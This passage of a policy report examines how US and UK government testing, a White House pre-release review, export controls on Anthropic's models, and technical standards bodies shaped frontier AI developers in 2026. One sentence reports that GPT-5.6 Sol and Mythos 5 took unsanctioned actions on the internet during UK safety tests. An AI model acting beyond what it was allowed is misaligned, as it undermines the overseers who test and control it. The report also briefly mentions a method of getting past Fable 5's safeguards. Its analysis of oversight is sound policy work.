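In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release. Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incident, but *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) found no public explanation of why it had treated Mythos 5.1 differently from Mythos 5. The incident may be the reason, but this has not been confirmed.

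Later that month the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The request covered models that the companies released on 22 September, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. An American official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, unless American officials had reviewed them first.

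The administration withdrew the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. American developers could again give Britain early access without defying their own government. Informal pressure from the US had temporarily overridden Britain's voluntary arrangement with developers. British testers had not become less skilled between July and September, so skill alone could not have sustained their access.

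### Private evaluators inside the developers

In late 2026 developers began giving private evaluators a more permanent position. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

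Evaluators who work inside a company can see how it makes decisions and uses its models internally, which a test of one finished model would miss. Their right to publish also makes it harder for the company to report only the findings it has dealt with. But private evaluators lack a government's secret intelligence and its direct links to the agencies that defend hospitals and power grids. Bank examiners also act with a regulator's authority, whereas a developer chooses which private evaluators to admit. These arrangements therefore complement government testing rather than replace it.

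Both announcements came within two months of the White House accord in which developers agreed to independent audits. The accord may have encouraged them, but METR and Apollo Research had worked with developers for years, and the July incidents had given companies other reasons to seek outside scrutiny. Without more evidence, the new access can't be attributed to the accord.

### Attributed, coincident or symbolic

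The repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic made after government tests can be attributed to those tests, because the developers link the repairs to particular findings. The repairs changed products that many people use. The agreements to share unreleased models can also be attributed to the institutes, since developers could not have given this access without institutes to receive it. But developers have given access unevenly, and it has been easy to interrupt.

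Most of the general improvement in safeguards coincided with government testing rather than resulting from it. Testers strengthened some developers' defences, but differences between companies seem to depend mainly on how much each chose to invest. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled or substantially delayed a release because UK AISI or CAISI objected. If a developer launches a model before the testers finish, the test is only a symbolic check on release, even if its findings lead to repairs later. The testing of Fable 5 came close to being symbolic in this way.

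## Voluntary pre-release review backed by government power

The White House had been influencing OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases for three months when it asked them in September 2026 to keep new models from British testers. On 2 June, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks after that OpenAI restricted a launch at officials' request. No law requires a developer to agree to such a request, but a company may not feel free to refuse just after the government has forced a rival to withdraw its best product.

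### How the review works

An executive order tells federal agencies what to do and does not by itself bind companies. Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of models that are unusually good at hacking. It has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
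2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Participation is optional for developers. A separate clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

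The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define a trusted partner, limit how long partners have exclusive access to the model, or specify when everyone else can use it. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the review.

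An earlier draft would have given the government access for 90 days. The White House invited the heads of the leading developers to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, had called him that morning. Sacks told the president that parts of the industry worried a voluntary review could become licensing and slow American companies. The shorter period in the final order helped win the industry's support.

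### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports Sacks's account that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Sacks, the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, and used export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially meant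 asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions another claim, that Anthropic had upset the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but never one this broad. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country.

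It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A user gets answers but never receives the weights, and the Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can partly copy a model by training its own on those answers. The Harvard essay describes the legal backing as novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

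On 26 June the Commerce Department let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. In its letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

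### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

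OpenAI agreed and opened the preview on 26 June. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step towards wider availability while it worked with the administration on the new framework.

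During the preview, CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the public launch, which followed on 9 July. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

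### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release it, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September.

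The two sides agreed later that month on a narrower set of documents, but on 30 October the government refused to hand over any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that the government had to provide, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. The government argues that releasing the records could damage national security, expose confidential business information or reveal internal legal advice. It is not known to have published the framework since, and no court is known to have ruled on the refusal.

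The index is still the best public evidence of how the review worked in practice. Twenty-eight of the records are messages to AI labs, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that name the partners cleared to use a model before its release. The government says it took these names from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. Officials were therefore deciding which customers could have early access, and they continued to do so for at least ten weeks after GPT-5.6 came out.

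Protect Democracy also asked for the legal authority behind the framework. The only record the government identified on this point is a 24 May draft of the executive order, which it is withholding. The final order invokes no statute on AI.

### Request or threat

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on the day of the preview that GPT-5.6 was launching to a limited group "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", and gave the government's request as the reason. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the message. It is usually hard to know what a developer would have done without the government's involvement, but Altman's statement is strong evidence that OpenAI would not have chosen a staged release at that moment. OpenAI's own post does give the model's growing abilities as a further reason for a phased release.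 Staged releases were also not new, since Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos model to selected partners in April.

It is harder to say why OpenAI agreed. The company described its decision as voluntary, and no one has published a message in which an official threatened it. The Information reports that Altman told staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. OpenAI may have expected cooperation to settle the government's concerns quickly, or it may have expected trouble if it refused. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models, which would have reduced the danger to OpenAI.

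However, OpenAI had recently seen what could follow a refusal. By Sacks's account, Anthropic had turned down a request and then lost both models. Another official gave Axios a similar account, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic's models were still offline when OpenAI made its decision, and nobody outside the government knew when they would return.

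The cost of a promise, set against the cost of harsher action, gives a rough idea of how large the threat had to be. OpenAI gave up 13 days of open sales, and Anthropic's shutdown lasted about 18 days. If a day of either cost the same, fear alone would justify complying only if it lowered the chance of a shutdown by more than

13 ÷ 18 ≈ 72 percentage points.

But a shutdown cuts off customers who already depend on the model, whereas a preview still brings in some revenue. If a day of shutdown cost four times as much as a day of delay, the required reduction would fall to 13 ÷ (4 × 18), or about 18 percentage points. The fourfold cost is invented, and OpenAI could not have known in advance how long either would last, but the calculation shows that a moderate fear of export controls could have been enough to justify the preview. The request was the immediate cause of the limited preview, and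 the threat very probably made it harder to refuse.

By the same logic, the arrangement weakens if cooperation doesn't lower the risk of a shutdown, because developers then have less reason to cooperate. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, but officials still disabled the model. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, stresses that they did so within 24 hours of a complaint from another company.

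### Safeguards, timing and access

The dispute with Anthropic led the company to train a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon had reported. Anthropic said the classifier worked in more than 99% of cases. According to the Free Press Journal, the company also said that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". That praise makes it harder to argue that the old safeguards were weak enough to justify withdrawing the model.

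Anthropic might have built the classifier anyway, since companies routinely fix faults of this kind. But it considered this fault minor, and having its models offline gave the company a strong reason to act quickly. The export controls probably sped up the repair, but they were a binding order, so the repair is evidence of the effect of legal force.

There is less sign of a change in GPT-5.6's safeguards. OpenAI reported spending several weeks attacking its own system before the preview, as well as more than 700,000 GPU-hours of computing time on automated attacks. Much of that work probably came before the government's request. Neither OpenAI nor CAISI has publicly identified a fault that the extra testing in late June and early July found, or a repair that followed. OpenAI's account of CAISI's work in 2025 described both faults and repairs.

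A delay can still improve safety if defenders use the time. A hospital or power company that gets a strong hacking model before criminals do can search its own software for vulnerabilities and fix them. An official made a similar argument about Fable 5, telling Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. OpenAI, by contrast, argued that a small preview also keeps the model from most defenders. Figures on how many vulnerabilities the trusted partners found and fixed during those 13 days would help settle this, but none are public.

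The review also concerns who can use a model after release, so it does little about dangers that arise earlier. For example, limiting the number of customers would not have prevented the unsanctioned actions that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 both took on the internet during the British institute's tests in July.

### The dispute over de facto licensing

Supporters of a voluntary review can point to its speed. The agencies designed the framework in two months, while Congress had not set up a process for reviewing models. Legislation could take years, and developers release new models every few months. The review also draws on the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers, and it is harder for a company to train its models to pass a secret test.

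Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the May draft, even with its 90-day period, because they thought the security benefits were worth the delay. They also argued that having no order would be worse, because officials would still get access to models, but through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* identifies a longer-term benefit, since any future mandatory system would need a government benchmark that can detect dangerous abilities.

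Events in June weakened Frazier and Rozenshtein's argument about private channels. The order was already in force when Commerce sent its secret letter to Anthropic and the White House made its request to OpenAI. Officials still decided case by case despite having a written process, although the agencies had not yet finished the framework.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. But it objects that officials can now decide in secret which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It gives the example of an administration that lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election but not the other's. There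 is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect without published criteria.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides whether a model has crossed it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. These changes would slow the review somewhat but not require the government to reveal the classified test.

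Some critics want stronger government powers. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argues that licensing may be necessary but that the version created in June was arbitrary and came after customers were already using the model. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. War on the Rocks concludes that the voluntary approach failed and that the country needs the kind of body the order was written to avoid creating. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, worries instead that the government has acquired a kill switch it could use whenever someone reports a vulnerability.

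Sacks's own conduct supports the critics. In May he passed on the warning that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, and in June he defended using export controls on a company that had turned down a request.

In the summer of 2026, the review worked almost like licensing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because each waited for officials before offering a leading model to everyone. Whether it continues to work that way depends on what happens when a developer refuses a request. No company is known to have done so since the agencies finished the framework. If one did and released its model without punishment, the White House's description of the review as voluntary would be much more believable.

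### The constitutional limit on official threats

American officials are free to ask, argue and criticise, but the First Amendment limits their use of threats to suppress speech. The leading recent case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group and had offered to be lenient about one insurer's unrelated violations in exchange for its help.

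The Court held that an official may not use the power of her office to punish or suppress speech she dislikes, either directly or through a third party. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand her conduct, in context, as a threat of government action. Courts look at the official's words and tone, her power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences. The Court decided only that the NRA's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation.

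Some of this fits GPT-5.6. The government had power over OpenAI and had just used it against a competitor, so a court could find an implied threat even if officials were polite. But *Vullo* also requires that the threat be aimed at speech, and the stated purpose of the request was to stop people from using a model to attack computers, not to suppress an opinion. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. The case for protecting a model's written answers as speech is probably stronger than the case for protecting its weights, but it is weaker when the answer is a working attack on a computer.

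It is also unclear who would sue. OpenAI says it acted voluntarily, and it has a continuing relationship with the government to protect. A customer who had to wait could try. But in *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that people who said officials had pushed social media companies to remove their posts lacked standing, because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the companies' own judgment, were likely to cause them further harm. OpenAI's customers would face a similar problem, although Altman's statement about the cause of the delay would help them.

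*Vullo* therefore probably does not prohibit a request to delay a model because of its hacking abilities. The ruling would be much more relevant if officials made early approval depend on a model's political answers, which the Center for American Progress fears they could do in secret. Anthropic might also have a claim if it could prove that officials imposed the export controls to punish it for its public positions. It is in a separate court fight with the Pentagon, but the Pentagon's hostility does not prove why another department imposed the controls.

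### Open-weight and foreign models

The order does not exempt models whose weights anyone can download, but *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the August framework as covering models whose developers do not release their code. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models as unknown to outsiders.

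An exemption for open-weight models would leave the releases that are hardest to reverse without review, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Export controls are also a weaker threat for these models, because the rules make an exception for widely published software. Review before release would therefore matter more for an open-weight model than for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

The order refers only to "AI developers", so foreign developers could take part, but a Chinese company has little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model, and the White House has less power over it than over OpenAI. War on the Rocks warns that unpredictable shutdowns could push customers towards Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good. A short delay of an American model can still help defenders if Chinese models with the same abilities arrive later, but the benefit shrinks as Chinese developers catch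 up.

### How much the request changed

The limited preview of GPT-5.6 can be attributed to a specific government request. OpenAI had planned an open launch, restricted it after the request, said publicly that it would have preferred not to, and launched widely after government testing. Few other cases of government influence on AI developers have such clear evidence of what the company would otherwise have done. The request changed the date of the wide release and the list of early users. The clearance messages that continued into September suggest that government selection of early users continued beyond this model.

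GPT-5.6's stronger safeguards are at most a coincident change, because OpenAI appears to have built most of them before officials asked for a delay. Fable 5's new classifier can be attributed largely to the government's export controls, not to a voluntary review. The August framework can't yet be placed on the scale. It may have led developers to improve their models' defences, or it may only have decided which customers got the models first. The records that could show which are among the 60 pages the government is withholding.

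## Technical standards and the bodies that write them

Governments influence developers more slowly through technical standards than through a request from the White House, but anyone can read or buy the finished text. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that houses CAISI, publishes voluntary guidance on AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies in Geneva, jointly publish standards that companies can seek certification against. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the EU's AI Act at the European Commission's request.

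### How a voluntary standard gains force

A technical standard is voluntary when it is first published, but companies have more reason to follow it as others come to rely on it. Experts, many of them from companies, agree on a text, and some companies adopt it. For certain standards, a company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it complies. Buyers may then ask suppliers for the certificate, because checking a certificate is cheaper than inspecting a supplier. Insurers can consider it when they set premiums, and courts can treat the standard as evidence of what a careful company would do. Lawmakers can also reward companies that follow it. A company can still ignore the standard, but by then it may lose sales or legal protection by doing so.

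In the EU, the European Commission asks standards bodies to write a "harmonised standard" for a particular law, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. The EU has used this method since 1985 to keep technical detail out of its legislation. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the AI Act.

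American guidance gains force less formally. For example, the consultancy KPMG suggests in *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) that regulators may come to use a voluntary NIST document on AI and cybersecurity to judge whether a company took enough care.

### NIST's framework and guidance

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policies), map (work out where people will use a system and whom it could harm), measure (assess the risks) and manage (decide what to do about each risk). NIST wrote the framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI, including banks and hospitals. It therefore sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept.

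In July 2024 NIST published the final version of a companion document for generative AI, as Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) records. The document applies the four functions to twelve risks, such as easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, leaks of private data, and false statements a model presents confidently. It suggests actions for each risk but does not set a pass mark.

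The NIST document closest to developers' own safety frameworks is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) wrote. It advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect the weights from theft, measure the risk, release the model only once the risk is under control, and watch for misuse afterwards. The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that supports open models, commented on the first and says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second. The comment period for the second draft closed in March 2025, but NIST is not known to have issued a final version.

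CAISI's more recent guidance is about measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft, open for comment until 31 March 2026, on how to run and report tests in which a computer scores a model's answers. A report on the statistics of such tests followed in February. The statistics matter because a benchmark is only a sample of the questions that testers could have asked. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

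√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04,

or four percentage points. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%, so a rival that scores 84% may be no better. A developer that understands this is less likely to mistake a lucky result for a safe model, but the calculation doesn't tell it what to do if the model is dangerous.

In July 2026 NIST also started a voluntary testing programme, in which developers run their models on data that is new to them. Defense One (2026) reports that the first tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The tests will show developers how their models compare, but not whether a model helps people build weapons or break into computers.

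The evaluation guidance has already reached other governments. A guide by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of evaluation institutes, refers readers to the CAISI draft and to METR's protocol for testing AI agents. This shows influence on government testers, who had good reason to agree on methods, but it does not show influence on developers.

NIST's guidance can also change with the administration. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk management framework. NIST says a revision is in progress, and the 2023 text remains available. The order did not target the parts most relevant to severe risks, such as testing and security. But a company that builds its procedures around the framework can't assume the next president will want the same text.

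### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO and IEC published their management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. To comply, a company has to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private auditors, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates. A second standard, published in 2025, sets requirements for the auditors.

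CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate holders. A certificate may cover only part of a company. Microsoft, for example, announced one for two products, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Bright Defense, which sells compliance services, says in its post *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* that OpenAI's certificate covers its consumer and business products and models.

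Reassuring customers is an obvious motive for certification. Bright Defense mentions an executive at the data company Snowflake who said that Amazon's certificate gave Snowflake confidence in its supplier. A certificate is useful to a buyer that cannot inspect Amazon itself, but it is evidence about management rather than about how well a safeguard works. CEPA stresses that certification does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude.

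Suppose a developer decides to test each new model for its ability to help someone grow a pathogen. It names a manager to run the test, records the result and sets a date to review the procedure. An auditor can confirm these steps whether the test was ten easy questions or a three-month laboratory trial. A technical standard would have to specify what the testers do, how hard they try to get past the safeguards, and what result should stop a release. None of the NIST or ISO documents sets such a result for severe risks.

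Management standards can still change what companies do, as researchers found in American factories that adopted ISO 14001, the environmental standard. A comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001 would need data on how long outside attackers took to break each developer's safeguards before and after certification, and the same data for uncertified developers. UK AISI collects some such data, but its published comparison does not name the developers.

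Anthropic, at least, had done much of the work before it received the certificate. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy three months before the standard existed, and later wrote that the certification "builds on our existing work". The audit may have led the company to keep better records or clarify who is responsible for what, but Anthropic has not attributed any change in its model testing to the audit.

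### Europe's late standards

CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Two years later the European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. The standards were due in August 2025, but by April the two bodies expected to finish in 2026 (Euronews, 2025). Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the delay on the complexity of the task, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and requirements in the AI Act that no existing international standard covered.

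A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 also delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Large American technology companies wanted it to serve as the European standard for quality management, according to an expert quoted in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying. The Commission ruled it unsuitable. ISO/IEC 42001 covers risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said that the ISO definition of risk could have let a company weigh harm to people against its own profit. JTC 21 eventually went through the text line by line and departed from it where the Act required something different.

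In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The quality management standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. The Commission gave it legal effect by citing it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

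EN 18286 mainly helps companies comply with one article of the EU AI Act, and standards on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity were still to come. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it claims that it "changes everything". Companies also have less reason to hurry now that the EU has postponed the main deadline for high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

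These standards cover AI for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Frontier models fall under separate rules, for which the EU uses a code of practice. OpenAI might need EN 18286 if it sold a tool for screening job applicants, but following the standard would not require the company to protect its model weights better or test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

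### Who sits on the committees

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, and its code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 78 (55%) worked for companies or consultancies, 23 (16%) for universities or think tanks and 13 (9%) for civil society groups. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee, Amazon two and Google at least one. The investigation does not mention anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic.

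The Commission cites a survey that JTC 21 ran in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of respondents. Neither count is complete, because the campaign group's omits members who do not list their role on LinkedIn and the survey omits anyone who did not answer. The survey's "independents" might also include people the campaign group would class as consultants.

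The number of members is a poor measure of influence, because a company with offices in several countries can join the national standards body in each, and the national delegations vote on drafts. The EU-funded groups that represent consumers and workers do not have a vote. One expert described a meeting in which people from seven countries made the same point and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, though a delegation's leader has to present the position its members agreed.

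Companies can also influence the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the work, says that drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, and that a company can submit its internal policy and "set the frame". The company then has less to change if the final standard stays close to that policy.

The Commission responds that writing usable standards takes industry expertise, and that companies will be the ones applying them. Those are good reasons to involve companies, but not to hide who they are. After a campaign group complained about this secrecy, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry. In November 2026 she found no maladministration, but she asked the Commission to ensure more openness from the standards bodies (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency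 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Public officials have some control over the standards. Seven Commission staff are registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. Officials can't write the text, but the Commission can refuse to cite a standard, which would leave companies without the legal benefit they want. This is partly why the committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

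### The Frontier Model Forum

The frontier developers that are hard to find on the European committee have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. To join, a company has to show that it can build or deploy frontier models, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

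Government prompting probably contributed to the Forum's creation. Five days before the launch, the four founders had accepted the White House commitments, which included setting up or joining a forum for shared safety standards. Five days is too short to plan a new organisation, so the companies must have been working on it while they negotiated with the White House. Officials may have asked for the Forum, or the companies may have promised something they already intended to do. The Forum's annual report does not credit a government with the idea.

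The Forum publishes reports on how to assess dangerous abilities, set thresholds, build safeguards and use outside assessors. The reports are guides rather than certifiable standards, and the Forum does not audit its members against them. In May 2025 it described an emerging consensus among developers on when a model's biological abilities should trigger further assessment or stronger safeguards, which is closer to technical practice than anything in ISO/IEC 42001.

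Members also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about ways to bypass safeguards, threats to their models, and the models' dangerous abilities. Twenty months earlier, they had promised the White House that they would share such information. That promise may have contributed to the agreement, but sharing also benefits the members, because a method that bypasses one company's safeguards may work on another's.

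The Forum also manages a $12 million research fund, paid for by its founders and philanthropists, which supported the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions, with photographs and microscope images, about solving practical problems in virus research. Developers' safety teams can use it to check whether a model could help someone carry out dangerous laboratory work. Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4, so a shared test did become part of a frontier developer's practice, but private money paid for it.

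### Whether standards lead or follow

Much of the evidence suggests that standards follow what the leading developers already do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had detailed safety policies before NIST published its first draft on misuse in July 2024, so the draft cannot have prompted them. The Frontier Model Forum describes its report on testing for dangerous abilities as a "snapshot of current practices". Companies also have an interest in writing standards they already meet.

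Such a standard can still be useful if it brings weaker developers up to the level of the best. A company writing its first safety framework can learn from the Forum's reports how others set thresholds. Shared wording also makes it easier for buyers and officials to notice what a developer has left out.

METR's count of safety frameworks gives a rough test of the Forum's effect. By December 2025 all six Forum members had published one, compared with six of the other fourteen companies that signed at Seoul. Selection may explain some of the gap, because the Forum admits only companies with a record of safety work. Three members had frameworks before Seoul, but Microsoft, a founding member, had not published one after ten months in the Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in the same month that they signed the Seoul commitments, so the effect of joining can't be separated from the effect of signing.

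The claim that the Forum spreads safety practice is therefore plausible but unproven. The Forum can do little for developers that do not want its advice, and these are the developers for whom spreading practice matters most. Mistral, for example, could read the Forum's public reports but still missed the Seoul deadline.

### What the standards changed

Developers' certificates can be attributed to ISO/IEC 42001, since they would not exist without it. But non-governmental bodies wrote the standard, and customers seem to have done more than governments to make companies want certification. A certificate that only records procedures a company already had is a symbolic response, even if the procedures are good.

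NIST's guidance has at most coincided with changes in how frontier developers manage severe risks. Its misuse guidance came too late to shape the leading companies' first policies. Its general framework, from 2023, preceded those policies and may have influenced them, but no public evidence links it to a particular safeguard or delayed release.

The Forum's information-sharing agreement is a real change, and the White House promise may have helped bring it about. It is safer to class the change as coincident, because the companies had their own reasons to sign the agreement and took 20 months to do so.

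The clearest government influence was on the text of a standard. The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, and the European committee wrote a standard closer to the law. The resulting change in what companies will have to do to gain the legal benefit has been attributed to the Commission, but it does not yet show that any frontier developer has changed how it tests, secures or releases a model.

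## Safe harbors

Some American lawmakers have tried to get companies to follow standards by rewarding those that do. The usual reward is a safe harbor, which protects a company from a lawsuit, fine or other penalty if it meets stated conditions.

Safe harbors vary in strength. Immunity bars a claim altogether. An affirmative defence also defeats a claim, but the company has to prove that it met the conditions. A rebuttable presumption only makes the court start by assuming that the company took reasonable care, and the other side can bring evidence that it did not.

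Lawmakers and researchers have proposed safe harbors for developers whose products cause harm, outsiders who test models, and rival companies that exchange safety information.

### When a developer would accept

Let c be the extra yearly cost of meeting the conditions and D the damages a developer might have to pay. If q is the yearly chance of paying them without the protection and r the chance with it, the bargain is worth accepting when

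c < (q − r) × D.

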